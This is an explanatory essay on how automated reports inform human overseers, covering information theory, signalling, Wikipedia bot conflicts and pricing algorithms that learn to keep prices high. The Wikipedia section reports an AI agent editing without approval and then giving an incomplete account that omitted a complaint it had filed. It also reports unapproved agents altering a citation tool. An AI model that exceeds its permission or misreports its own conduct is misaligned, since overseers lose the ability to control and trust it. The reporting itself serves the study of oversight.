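# Oversight signals when machines both write and read the reports

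## How a report informs a person, and what changes when machines write and read it

An oversight signal is a message from which the person responsible for a system can learn how it is doing. People used to write and read most of these messages. In a growing number of workplaces, a program now writes the report, a second program reads it, and the responsible person sees only what the second program sends on. For example, monitoring software opens tickets that other software sorts, and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision) write accounts of their own work for AI reviewers. How much the responsible person can still learn depends on a few quantities that apply to both people and programs, which a night watchman's log can illustrate.

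A watchman walks round a warehouse, tries each door and writes down the result in a log. The watchman is the *sender*, the person or program that produces the report. A clerk gets the log first and is the *reader*, the person or program that receives the report and decides what happens to it. The head of security is the *overseer*, the human who is responsible for the building and can step in. The path from watchman to clerk to head of security is the *reporting channel*. Most lines in the log are *status reports*, routine messages on how things stand, such as "door 14, 2:10 a.m., locked". A line such as "door 14 forced, come now" is an *escalation*, a message sent upward because someone judges that it needs a higher authority or a human. The clerk performs *triage* by sorting the lines into those to act on, those to pass up and those to close.

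Door sensors and a short program can replace the watchman, and a language model can replace the clerk. "Overseer" here always means a person.

### What one report is worth

The *informational value* of a report is how much it should change the overseer's beliefs, and whether that change could alter a decision. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the size of the change.

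Suppose the warehouse has 100 doors and a sensor program checks each of them once a night for 1,000 nights, which makes 100,000 checks. In 1% of checks the door is unlocked, and an unlocked door counts as a fault. That 1% is the *base rate*: how common real problems are among all the cases that could give rise to a report. The program reports 90% of the faults and, by mistake, 5% of the healthy doors. So the 1,000 faults produce 900 reports and the 99,000 healthy checks produce 4,950. Of the 5,850 reports that go out, 900 point to a real fault. In symbols:

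P(fault | report) = (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.154

This 15.4% is the *precision* of the reports, the share that point to a real problem. The *miss rate*, the share of real problems that never reach the overseer, is 10%. The sensor catches nine faults in ten and errs on only one healthy door in twenty, yet more than five in six of its reports are false because healthy doors outnumber faulty ones 99 to 1.

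Using odds gives the same result more quickly. Before any report, the odds of a fault are 1 to 99. A faulty door is 18 times as likely as a healthy one to set off a report (0.90 divided by 0.05), so a report multiplies the odds by 18. The odds become 18 to 99, which is a probability of 15.4%.

Whether a 15.4% chance of a fault matters depends on what the head of security can do about it. If a visit to a door costs $20 and an unlocked door costs the company $100 on average, a visit after a report saves an expected $15.40 and isn't worth making. The report doesn't change the decision, even though it raises the probability of a fault fifteenfold. If an unlocked door costs $1,000, a visit is worth making after a report but not without one.

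Information theory measures information in bits, which allows channels to be compared without fixing the costs first. One bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. Learning that something of probability p has happened gives log₂(1/p) bits, so rarer events give more. In the warehouse, an unlocked door gives 6.6 bits and a locked one about 0.014. The *entropy* is the average number of bits per check, with each outcome weighted by its frequency. Here it is 0.081 bits, and a perfect report would deliver all of it.

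An imperfect report leaves some of that uncertainty in place. After a report the head of security is still quite unsure (0.62 bits), and after no report much less so (0.012 bits). Since reports are rare, the average uncertainty that remains is 0.048 bits. The difference between the two averages, 0.081 minus 0.048, is the *mutual information* between the doors and the reports:

I(fault; report) = H(fault) − H(fault | report) ≈ 0.033 bits

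H stands for entropy, and the bar means "once the report is known". *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) gives this subtraction as the right measure of how much information gets through a noisy line. By that measure, the sensor program delivers about two fifths of the information a perfect one would.

### Rereading a report and inspecting the door

Suppose there is a second program between the sensor program and the head of security. Suppose first that it only rereads the reports, finds nothing in them to help it tell true from false, and in effect passes on 90% of them at random. Precision stays at 15.4%, because the program drops true and false reports at the same rate. The head of security gets 10% fewer reports and hears about 81% of faults instead of 90%, and the information falls to about 0.028 bits.

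Suppose instead that the reading program uses a camera to check every door the sensor program reports, and passes on 90% of the true reports and 10% of the false ones. Precision then rises to 62%.

| Channel | Reports that reach the overseer | Real faults among them | Precision | Miss rate | Information per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor program alone | 5,850 | 900 | 15.4% | 10% | 0.033 bits |
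| With a reader that only rereads | 5,265 | 810 | 15.4% | 19% | 0.028 bits |
| With a reader that inspects the door | 1,305 | 810 | 62% | 19% | 0.048 bits |

Both readers lose the same number of faults. The inspecting reader visits only reported doors, so it cannot find the 100 faults the sensor program missed, and it wrongly closes the reports of another 90. A higher bit count therefore doesn't make a channel better for every purpose. If one unlocked door could ruin the company, the head of security may prefer 5,850 reports that include 900 faults to 1,305 that include 810. A reader that forwards every report with its own finding attached avoids this choice, because the miss rate returns to 10% and the information rises to about 0.051 bits.

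The contrast between the two readers is an instance of a theorem, the *data-processing inequality*. Let F be the state of the door, R the sensor program's report and M the message that the reader sends on. If M depends on F only by way of R, then

I(F; M) ≤ I(F; R)

In a lecture at Duke University, Xie summarizes the theorem as "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference." Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply it to messages between AI agents, using an argument that needs no logarithms. Anyone who holds the original report can run the reader's procedure on it, including any random steps, and then do whatever the overseer would have done with the result. So the best decision rule for someone with the original is at least as good as the best rule for someone with the reader's version.

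The inequality applies only when the condition "only by way of" holds. The camera breaks that condition because it is a second path from the door to the message. This makes the camera an *independent check*, a look at the system itself that does not rely on the report. A repair schedule that the sensor program never had would also be a second path. For teams of AI agents, *PACE* (2026) lists outside tools and contexts split between agents among the ways around the bound.

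One objection to relying too heavily on the theorem is that it compares the reader's version with an ideal use of the original, and nobody reads 5,850 log lines ideally. Suppose each report includes the sensor's battery level, and most false reports come from weak batteries. A program that discards the weak-battery reports will raise precision without checking any doors. It adds no information to the log, but it uses information that a tired human would have overlooked. Tran and Kiela argue that when a reader uses long material badly enough, a well-organised digest may serve better than the full text, though never better than an ideal use of the full text. A rise in precision is therefore not by itself proof that anyone has checked the system.

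A reader can also go back to the sender with questions. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (2025) describes a test on LongHealth, a set of questions about long patient records. A small language model summarised the material, and a much larger one could send it follow-up queries for three rounds. The mutual information in the summaries rose with the questioning but stopped improving after two rounds. The inequality still holds, because the small model had the records all along and its first summary had left things out.

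### When silence is informative

Accuracy is a poor guide to how much information a report carries, especially when faults are rare. A log that reads "all well" on every line, whatever the state of the doors, may be right in 99% of checks. It still carries zero bits, because the line is the same whether a door is locked or unlocked and so gives the reader no reason to think either more likely. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on information theory give the general rule that mutual information is never negative and is zero exactly when the two quantities are independent. Shannon described a similar case, a line so noisy that the digits received have nothing to do with the digits sent. Half of them are still correct, but flipping a coin at the receiving end would do as well.

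When the sensor program sends no report, the probability of a fault drops from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 940. Silence is this informative because the program was running, checked the door, and would have reported nine faults in ten. If any of these conditions fails, silence is weaker evidence. If the program is down for half of all checks and nobody knows which half, silence lowers the probability only to about 1 in 180. If the program is down permanently, the probability stays at 1 in 100, even though the log looks the same as when the program is running and has nothing to report.

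When one AI agent passes a message to another, standard designs give the receiving agent no procedure for confirming that it has understood the message as the sender meant it, according to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The system assumes success unless something detects an error, so the absence of a complaint from the receiving agent is weak evidence that it understood the report correctly.

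Routine status reports exist partly to solve this problem. From a line for door 14 at 2:10, a reader can tell "looked and found nothing" from "did not look", provided that only a real check can produce the line. Security firms once used watchclocks for this. A numbered key hung on a chain at each checkpoint, and the guard turned it in a clock that printed the key's number and the time on a paper disc inside. The disc showed that the guard had stood at door 14 at 2:10, but the firm still had to trust that the guard had tried the handle.

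When the sender has something to gain, the receiver can even infer bad news from silence. Suppose several security firms keep such discs, each wants to look as diligent as possible, and clients know that the discs exist. The most diligent firm shows its discs. Clients now think less of the firms that show nothing, so the best of those shows its discs too, and so on until only the worst firm has no reason to show its own. *Strategic information transmission with verifiable messages* (1997) cites earlier work for the general result that, if messages are verifiable and the sender always prefers the receiver's action to move in the same direction, the sender reveals the truth in every equilibrium (a stable pattern of behaviour and belief). The argument fails when the overseer does not know that proof was available.

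### Costly reports and cheap talk

The watchclock also shows why a report that takes effort can be more useful than one that takes none. A guard who makes the round anyway gets the stamp for a few seconds' work, while one who would rather stay in the chair has to walk the whole round to get it. The economist Michael Spence built a theory on this difference in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). The senders are job applicants, the signal is education, and the central condition is that the signal must be easier to get for the people it truly describes.

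Spence's worked example has two groups of workers, worth 1 and 2 to an employer who cannot tell them apart. A unit of education costs the less productive group 1 and the more productive group ½, and does not affect how well anyone works. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to everybody else. Less productive workers get no education if 1 > 2 − y*, and more productive workers get y* units if 2 − y*/2 > 1. Any threshold between 1 and 2 satisfies both conditions, so the employer can identify each worker's group from their education.

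If a tool halves the less productive group's cost of studying, that group chooses not to study only if y* is above 2. The other group still studies only if y* is below 2, so no threshold separates them any longer. *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for Spence's Nobel prize, gives the general condition that signalling can succeed only if its cost differs sufficiently among the senders.

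Job applications became less informative after language models arrived. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Before the models came into wide use, tailoring an application one standard deviation more closely to the job improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26. Afterwards, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job. In a simulated market without the signal, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often.

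On the same platform, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52% after the site launched an AI writing tool. It fell for letters that people had written without the tool as well, because employers could not see which were which. They gave more weight to workers' reputation scores instead. (GPT-4 had come out a month before, so the tool may not account for the whole fall.)

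A signal can stay informative even when AI makes it easy to imitate. In Vaccari's model (*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, 2026), able senders can sometimes still stand out, but they have to produce more, and the extra effort can outweigh what AI saves them. They can also turn to evidence that AI is less able to supply, such as a supervised work trial. These results are all about applicants competing for jobs. They apply to status reports only where the overseer used to treat effort as evidence, as with a long, careful incident report that must have taken somebody an hour.

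Economists use the term *cheap talk* for messages that take no money or effort to send and that the receiver cannot verify. Such messages can still inform an overseer who wants the same thing as the sender. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture on the subject explains that with common interests, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything. With directly opposed interests, the messages convey no information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out the cases in between and finds that the sender reports only a range in which the truth lies. In its model, messages are more informative when the two parties' preferences are closer.

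For example, suppose a fault's severity is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the overseer wants the response to match the severity, and the sender always wants a response 0.1 higher. Exact figures are then useless, because the sender would inflate them and the overseer would know it. The most the sender can usefully report is one of two words, "minor" for a severity below 0.3 or "serious" for one above. The overseer responds to "minor" with 0.15 and to "serious" with 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. A sender who sees a severity of exactly 0.3 would like a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both, and so has no reason to prefer either word. The same reasoning can apply to a program, even if it doesn't want anything. If its makers tuned it to keep the number of alarms down, an overseer should discount its reports much as they would those of a watchman reluctant to raise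 the alarm.

### What automation changes

When programs both write and read reports, the same arithmetic applies, but the numbers that go into it change. Most visibly, reports take less effort to produce. A program can log every door every minute, which makes a gap in the log stand out. But organisations may also be tempted to monitor things that hardly ever go wrong. If the same sensor program monitors doors with a base rate of 0.1% instead of 1%, its precision falls from 15.4% to 1.8%. People who receive mostly false alarms tend to respond to fewer alarms. A detailed report also no longer shows that anyone put effort into it.

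Automation also makes *shared errors* more likely. These are mistakes that sender and reader both make, so the reader does not catch the sender's. The inspecting reader reached 62% precision because the camera exposed nine false reports in ten. Suppose that half of the false reports come from something that misleads both sensor and camera, such as a locked door that looks ajar. The reader then passes on all of that half and a tenth of the rest, and precision drops to 23%. Two programs that come from the same developer or use the same data are likely to share such weaknesses, as is any reader that starts from the sender's account. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) cites a study in which reading the work first made the check worse. Software tests written by language models detected 25% of faults when the models wrote them alongside the code and 14% when they wrote them after it.

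A *feedback loop* is an arrangement in which each program's output is the other's input. Suppose the sensor program reports door 14, the reading program enters "possible fault, door 14" in a shared log, and the sensor program treats that entry as new evidence when it next estimates the risk. One sensor reading now counts twice, which raises the odds from 18:99 to 324:99, a probability of 77%. Another round raises it to 98%. The correct figure is still 15.4%, since nobody has looked at the door again. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) proves a similar bound for language models that reason in several steps: as long as no outside evidence enters, their outputs cannot contain more information about the evidence than the first round did, though the bound does not limit their confidence.

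Spence's job market also contains a loop. Employers set wages based on their beliefs, the wages shape what applicants signal, and employers correct their beliefs by observing how the new employees perform. If a reading program closes every report on door 14 and nobody ever goes there, no such evidence arrives, and a mistaken rule for closing reports can stay in force indefinitely.

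## Wikipedia bots that undo each other's edits

Wikipedia has let programs edit its pages since its early years, and it keeps a public record of almost everything they do. A *Wikipedia bot* is a program that edits from its own account, without a person confirming each change. Bots fix spelling, undo vandalism, repair links and import data. *Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) cites a count in which bots made about 15% of all edits in 2014, although usually fewer than one in a thousand users is a bot.

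A page's history records each edit with the account's name, the time and usually an *edit summary*, a short description of the edit. A bot's operator writes the wording in advance and the program attaches it to every edit, so the summary is a status report from a machine. The overseers are the operators and the volunteer editors who look through the histories. In the cases below, other bots react to the changed text of the page, and only people read the summaries.

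### How bots get permission and how people stop them

Before a bot may edit articles on English Wikipedia, its operator has to apply to the Bot Approvals Group, a standing committee of volunteers, for permission to do one well-defined task. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, the operator should show that the bot is harmless and useful, performs only tasks for which there is consensus, and uses "appropriate, informative wording in all edit summaries". Any editor can then raise a problem with the operator, who has to respond or risk losing the approval. Any administrator can immediately block a malfunctioning bot's account, and the English edition had about 1,250 administrators in 2017.

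Speed is the main difficulty for the people watching. In *Bot policy/Archive 23* (2008), from Wikipedia's bot policy talk page, an editor complained of checking a watchlist one morning and finding that a faulty bot had made nearly 1,000 edits in two hours. Another editor replied that trials typically stop at 50 or 100 edits. The policy also usually requires bots to wait ten seconds between edits, or five if they are fighting vandalism.

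### Counting reverts from 2001 to 2010

A *revert* undoes an edit by restoring an earlier version of the page. People who repeatedly revert each other are usually arguing, and researchers had long used reverts to measure conflict among human editors. Tsvetkova and colleagues applied the measure to bots. Their data cover 13 language editions from Wikipedia's launch in January 2001 to a date between February 2010 and October 2011, depending on the edition.

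The study identified reverts by computing a digital fingerprint of an article's full text after every edit. If version 7 has the same fingerprint as version 4, the editor who saved version 7 has reverted the editor who saved version 5. To find the bots, the study searched for account names containing "bot", added accounts from an official list, and checked the user pages, which left 1,549 bots with known owners. It merged bots that had the same owner and dropped any revert between a bot and its owner.

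Over the ten years, each bot on English Wikipedia reverted other bots 105 times on average, while each human editor reverted other humans 3 times. The average for bots was 185 on the Portuguese edition and 24 on the German one. Tsvetkova and colleagues warned against reading too much into these averages, because bots edit far more than people do and a smaller share of their edits are reverts. The gap between the Portuguese and German bots disappears after adjusting for the number of edits.

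The second half of the study followed pairs of bots over time. For each pair, a line starts at zero, goes up by one whenever the first bot reverts the second, and goes down by one whenever the second reverts the first. Three numbers describe the line. *Latency* is the average time between reverts, on a logarithmic scale. The other two depend on r₁ and r₂, the number of times each bot reverted the other:

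imbalance = |r₁ − r₂| / (r₁ + r₂)

reciprocity = (changes of direction) / (r₁ + r₂ − 1)

If two bots take turns making six reverts, the imbalance is 0 and the reciprocity is 1. If one bot makes all six, the imbalance is 1 and the reciprocity is 0.

A clustering algorithm sorted all pairs with more than five reverts into four types: fast and one-sided, slow and one-sided, somewhat balanced, and well balanced. The researchers used these types as a convenient way to compare groups and did not treat them as natural categories. One of their two diagnostic tests indicated that the data did not cluster well. Human pairs were mostly one-sided, and their reverts typically came two minutes, a day or a year apart. Bot pairs were more balanced and slower, with reverts typically a month apart.

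Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that well-meant bots "may end up in continuous disagreement", sometimes for years. They attributed this to Wikipedia's volunteers each building and running bots "without a formal mechanism for coordination with other bot owners". Reverts between bots had risen throughout the decade, and the share of bot pairs that reverted each other had not fallen, which suggested to them that owners were not noticing conflicts any sooner.

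### The same record with the summaries included

In March 2013, a bot called Addbot undid 146,614 edits by other bots on English Wikipedia in 20 days. Judged only by account names and times, it would look like a bot out of control. Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, use the episode to show what such data leave out. Every article had carried a hidden list of links to its counterparts in other languages, which dozens of bots kept up to date, until a new central database called Wikidata made the lists redundant. Addbot's operator, Adam Shoreland, applied in February for permission to remove them and explained how the bot would check Wikidata first. The committee approved the task within two days, and Shoreland kept a public page showing where and when the bot would run.

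The first study's data end before 2013, so its examples didn't include Addbot, but its method would have counted every one of those edits as conflict. Geiger and Halfaker therefore built a new dataset of 924,945 bot-to-bot reverts in seven language editions from 2001 to 2016, including 561,936 in articles. Both had edited Wikipedia for more than ten years, and Halfaker worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs it. They had a stake in the site's reputation, but they also had the knowledge they needed for their method. They published their data and code.

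The two researchers first looked at the timing and number of reverts. Half of the reverts in articles came more than 62 days after the original edit, and in 93.9% of cases the reverted bot never reverted back on the same page. These figures made ongoing fights between bots unlikely but didn't show what the bots were doing, so the researchers picked individual cases and read the changes, summaries, approval requests and discussions.

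One case involved Xqbot and DarknessBot, which Tsvetkova's team had mentioned to journalists as an example of conflict. Both bots maintain *redirects*, pages that forward a reader from an alternative title to the real article. In February 2009, an editor renamed "Japan–United States relations" by putting spaces around the dash. The old redirects now led to a page that was itself a redirect, and within five hours Xqbot had pointed one of them straight at the new title. Seven months later another editor removed the spaces, citing the style manual, and DarknessBot changed the redirect back, along with 24 others over a few minutes. The two bots were running identical code for the same purpose, and only the two editors disagreed, about how to space the dash. In the log, though, the changes appear as one bot undoing another's work 25 times.

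Nobody could investigate half a million reverts this way, so Geiger and Halfaker used the edit summaries to classify them. Whenever they understood a type of case, they wrote a text pattern that matched its summaries, applied it to the whole dataset, and checked a random sample of the matches by hand. They repeated this process on the edits that were still unclassified and ended up with more than 60 patterns. Some relied on local habits, such as writing "per" followed by a link to the discussion that had authorised the change.

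The middle column of the table below gives each type's share of bot-to-bot reverts in English articles. The right-hand column covers all seven editions but includes only the reverts that look most like fighting, where the same two bots had more than one revert on the same page and less than 180 days passed between edit and revert.

| Type of edit | Share in English articles | Repeated reverts within 180 days, seven editions |
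|---|---|---|
| Links between language editions | 49.4% | 16,499 |
| Redirects | 45.2% | 10,388 |
| Templates (notices at the top of a page) | 1.7% | 291 |
| Categories | 0.7% | 356 |
| Other routine work | 0.2% | 101 |
| The word "revert" in the summary | 0.4% | 313 |
| Identified fights | 1.4% | 1,732 |
| Unclassified | 1.1% | 962 |

Links and redirects account for 95.8% of the reverts in articles across the seven editions. Geiger and Halfaker put genuine conflict at no more than 4% on their most cautious estimate, and at about 0.5% counting only the last three rows of the right-hand column.

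By these figures, someone who treats every bot-to-bot revert as a sign of conflict will be right at most 4% of the time. Selecting only the quick, repeated reverts raises this to about 10%, since 3,007 of those 30,642 fall in the last three rows. Even the reverts that look most like fights in the raw data are mostly maintenance, and this is clear only from the summaries.

### Fights that were real

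Some bots did get caught in a feedback loop, as pricing programs and trading algorithms can. Mathbot kept lists of mathematical topics and wrote its links in a long form, which FrescoBot was programmed to shorten wherever it appeared. Every month or two FrescoBot shortened the links in the lists, and Mathbot restored the long form at its next daily update. The loop ran from April 2010 to October 2012, and on a single page each bot reverted the other 41 times. It lasted because nobody noticed it for more than two years, not because either operator objected to what the other wanted. Mathbot's operator fixed it after it was noticed.

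A faster loop occurred in July 2016. Cyberbot II had approval to add archived copies to references with dead links, but a bug made it delete part of the reference instead. AnomieBOT, which repairs broken references, restored the text, and Cyberbot II deleted it again, each time with the edit summary "Rescuing 1 sources". The two bots reverted each other 396 times on 15 pages, and one of those pages had 41 reverts in four days.

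That summary read the same whether or not the edit worked, so it carried no information about success. Geiger and Halfaker point out that a summary records what the developer programmed the bot to say about an edit, which may differ from what the edit does. The summary still identified the task correctly, so people could tell whose bot it was and what it should have been doing. AnomieBOT provided the evidence of failure because it examined the reference itself, which made it an independent check, though nobody had intended it as one. Several editors alerted the faulty bot's developer, who switched it off, found the bug and posted an explanation.

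People can also cause a loop by updating the instructions for only one of the bots. In August 2009 an administrator set Cydebot to move articles on Super Nintendo games into a category with a longer name, but forgot to change the setting that RussBot relied on. RussBot moved all the articles back, and Cydebot moved them again. RussBot's developer was monitoring the bot closely, and the loop soon ended.

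### Where the two studies really disagree

The studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Tsvetkova and colleagues describe bots as reciprocating based on a pair's total reverts across the whole encyclopedia, while Geiger and Halfaker looked at one page at a time. Two bots that maintain links on many pages may well undo each other's edits over ten years without ever returning to the same page, so the first team can find balanced exchanges where the second finds hardly any replies.

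The studies also cover different periods. Bot-to-bot reverts in English articles rose about sevenfold from 2010 to 2013, when Wikidata took over the links, and later fell back. The median delay before a revert rose from 26 days in 2008 to 299 days in 2016. Figures for the whole period to 2016 therefore probably understate the conflict between bots in the first study's decade.

Reverts of links between language editions are the hardest to classify. Tsvetkova's team had found that most of the disagreement involved bots working on these links, and suspected that different naming rules across the editions led the bots to make conflicting edits. Geiger and Halfaker classify the same work as routine, because the bots were updating links after people renamed pages. But an edit summary that mentions language links shows only which task a bot was doing. Two bots doing that task could still point the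 same link to different articles, and the sample checks mainly confirmed that each pattern had caught the right kind of edit. If a fifth of the 16,499 quick, repeated link reverts were real disagreements, the count of possible fights would more than double. Even if all of them were, quick and repeated fights would make up only about 3.5% of the reverts in articles. Most of what the first study counted as fighting was therefore upkeep, as Geiger and Halfaker concluded.

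The first study still shows that bots that are harmless on their own can have incompatible rules, which a committee that approves one task at a time may not catch. Geiger and Halfaker report that in every conflict they examined, Wikipedia's editors had already found and resolved the problem. That is reassuring, but they found some of the conflicts through comments people had left (one summary mentioned "a (now blocked) bot"), so their method would be less likely to find a loop that nobody had noticed. Tsvetkova and colleagues wrote that disagreements were a small proportion of bots' activity and that they believed the conflict had ended with the move to Wikidata.

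Harmless and harmful patterns can look the same to someone who oversees programs through a log. When an administrator locks a Wikipedia page, one bot adds a notice to it, and another bot removes the notice when the lock expires. On a page that administrators lock repeatedly, the two bots can undo each other's edits for years, with an imbalance near 0 and a reciprocity near 1. Mathbot and FrescoBot produced much the same pattern. To tell these cases apart, an overseer needs to see the reason attached to each edit and know what the task is for.

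### When a language model writes the reason

A conventional bot's edit summary is fixed text in its code. "Fixing double redirect" appears when the redirect routine runs, so the phrase is good evidence of what the bot was attempting, even if the edit goes wrong. Because the wording repeats, two people were able to sort half a million reverts with a few dozen patterns. These reports take no effort to send, so they could easily be false, but operators mostly want what the other editors want, and anyone can compare the summary with the change.

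A language model can write a new summary for each edit, which may be better than a fixed phrase if the model reads the change first. For example, "removed part of a reference" would have exposed Cyberbot II's bug on the first page. Such a summary saves the overseer time, although comparing the two versions would show the same information. The change alone doesn't show which task an edit belongs to or who agreed to it. Generated text is least reliable on these points, because a model can write "per consensus" whether or not a discussion took place. The phrase is useful if it links to a discussion or an approval that people can open, but without a link it would probably read much the same on a good edit and a bad one.

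English Wikipedia's editors have become wary of AI-generated arguments in their own debates. *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence* describes a rule that limits the use of language models in formal discussions. Editors may close a new topic if no human is willing to put the ideas in their own words, and they reopen it once someone does. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* reports that administrators gained the power to delete certain AI-generated articles quickly. In March 2026, according to Semafor's *Wikipedia bans use of AI to ‘generate or rewrite’ articles*, a ban on generating or rewriting articles replaced an earlier rule that covered only articles written from scratch. Contributors may still use AI for translation and copy-editing. Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated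 content* quotes the condition that a human must review the suggestions and the model must add no content of its own.

An AI agent had tested the older arrangements that same month. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes how an account of that name wrote several new articles that could pass a casual look, until volunteers who check new pages recognised the style. The agent then said it ran on Claude, Anthropic's language model, and posted a notice on its user page accepting "responsibility for verifying the accuracy and sourcing" of its edits. The notice reads like the assurance a bot operator gives, but an operator can be questioned, repair the code and lose an approval. This agent had no approval, and although it named its operator, editors could not easily tell whether the name was right.

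An editor blocked the agent's account, which worked regardless of the agent's code. Another editor had already silenced the agent with a string of characters that triggers a safety feature in Claude, but the string failed on a second attempt, apparently because the operator had changed the code in between. On its blog, which Gizmodo quotes, the agent described its edits as "cited and accurate" and the block as fair. The Wikipedian noticed that the agent had left out a formal complaint it had posted against a human editor. Readers could discover the omission because the complaint was still in Wikipedia's record.

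The first agent had identified itself as an AI, but on 19 March editors reported a second account, HermeneuticMind, that they only suspected of being an agent. It was editing a range of articles through home internet connections and ignoring warnings. Many of the older safeguards flag accounts that edit unusually fast or in bulk, so they can miss an AI agent that edits at a human pace.

In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation announced that it had found edits by agents that it believes OpenAI operated. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the statement at length. Nearly all of the edits were tests in "sandbox" areas, which general readers do not see, but a few changed the settings of a citation tool, possibly to turn it into a relay for fetching data from other sites. Nobody had applied for bot approval. The edits were in the log, like Addbot's, but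 they had no approved task or known operator, so the Foundation had to investigate where they came from. It expressed concern about the effort this had taken. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that it demands, at a minimum, that website owners be able to identify AI companies' systems easily and choose how those systems interact with the owners' services. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's cofounder, says in AFP's *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says* that AI agents should not edit articles directly but could alert human editors to news that the editors would otherwise miss.

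## Pricing programs that set prices from each other's prices

Many online sellers let a program set their prices, and these programs often use rivals' prices as an input. When two such programs price the same product, each reacts to the other's output, much as Mathbot and FrescoBot did on Wikipedia. Unlike a Wikipedia edit, a price has no edit summary, so buyers, rivals, the sellers' own managers and competition authorities have to work out what produced it.

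### The $23.7 million book

In the spring of 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory at Berkeley went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book from 1992. Eisen recounts in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that the site listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91. By the next day, both new copies cost nearly $2.8 million.

Eisen kept reloading the page and worked out the two sellers' rules. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of a seller called bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. If B is bordeebook's price at the start of a round, its price at the end is

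new B = 1.270589 × 0.9983 × B ≈ 1.268 × B

Each round therefore raised the price by about 27%, and n rounds multiplied it by 1.268ⁿ. The rule fits the prices that Eisen wrote down. Applying the two multipliers in turn to $1,730,045.91 leads, within two dollars, to the $3,536,675.57 that bordeebook was asking at the end of the second day. Eight more rounds lead to the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. To get there from $100, the price has to grow by a factor of 236,987, which takes

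n = ln(236,987) / ln(1.2684) ≈ 52 rounds

At one round a day, the book could have had an ordinary price less than two months earlier.

Prices rise if the product of the two multipliers is above 1 and fall if it is below 1. Because profnath undercut bordeebook by 0.17%, any markup by bordeebook of more than about 0.17% would make prices rise. If both sellers had used profnath's rule, the product would have been 0.9966, and the price would have halved about every 204 rounds.

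Each rule made sense on its own. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to sell it for slightly less than anyone else. Bordeebook's rule looks odder, since it guaranteed the higher price. Eisen's preferred explanation is that bordeebook had no copy and was relying on its much longer record of good reviews to attract a buyer. It would then have needed a markup to cover buying profnath's copy. The rules had no upper limit, and it seems neither seller was watching the prices.

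An outsider noticed the loop while trying to buy the book, and the used copies on the same page made the error obvious. On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23. Bordeebook's then fell to $134.97, again 1.270589 times profnath's price, so its rule was apparently still running. If profnath's program had also gone back to its old rule, prices would have started climbing again.

### How programs can learn to keep prices high

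The fault in the book's pricing was noticeable because the price kept rising. Two programs can also settle on a price that is too high and stay there. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* how this can happen between programs that nobody has told to cooperate.

A simple market with two sellers shows what the programs have to learn. Each unit costs a seller $1, and each round has about 100 potential customers, some of whom buy from the more expensive seller or buy nothing. The figures below follow from the demand formula in that study.

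| | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive prices | $1.47 | $1.47 | $22.29 | $22.29 |
| Highest joint profit | $1.92 | $1.92 | $33.75 | $33.75 |
| A undercuts B | $1.66 | $1.92 | $41.17 | $20.08 |

When both sellers charge $1.47, neither can gain by changing its price alone. Both earn more at $1.92, but either could earn an extra $7.42 for one round by undercutting the other. If the other seller responds by dropping to $1.47 for even one round, the undercutter earns at most $22.29 in that round instead of $33.75, losing more than it gained. High prices can therefore last as long as each seller expects a quick response to any cut.

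The programs in the study used *Q-learning*, a method of learning by trial and error. Such a program keeps a table of estimates, one for every combination of last round's prices and the price it might charge now. Each estimate is the profit the program can expect from that choice, including profit in later rounds. After every round it corrects the entry it has just used:

new estimate = (1 − a) × old estimate + a × (profit now + d × best estimate for the next situation)

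Here a sets how fast the program learns, and d sets how much future profit counts. Nothing in the formula refers to the rival's profit or to an agreement.

At first the programs choose prices largely at random, so each sometimes undercuts the other. A program that stays at $1.92 while its rival charges $1.66 earns only $20.08, and its estimates gradually shift in favour of a lower price in that situation. The rival earns $41.17 from undercutting but makes low profits in the rounds that follow, which lowers its estimate for undercutting. After enough repetitions, that estimate can fall below its estimate for staying at $1.92. As the random trials become rarer, both programs keep charging $1.92.

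The programs in the experiment consistently ended up charging prices above the competitive level. A price cut set off a limited period of low prices and then a gradual return to high ones. Calvano and colleagues got the same result with more sellers, with sellers whose costs or demand differed, and under uncertain conditions.

In the example, the price rises 31%, from $1.47 to $1.92, and then stops rising. That increase is not much more than one round of the book loop. A maximum price of, say, $500 would have stopped the book's price early in its climb, but the price here would never reach a maximum of $5.

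### Petrol stations in Germany

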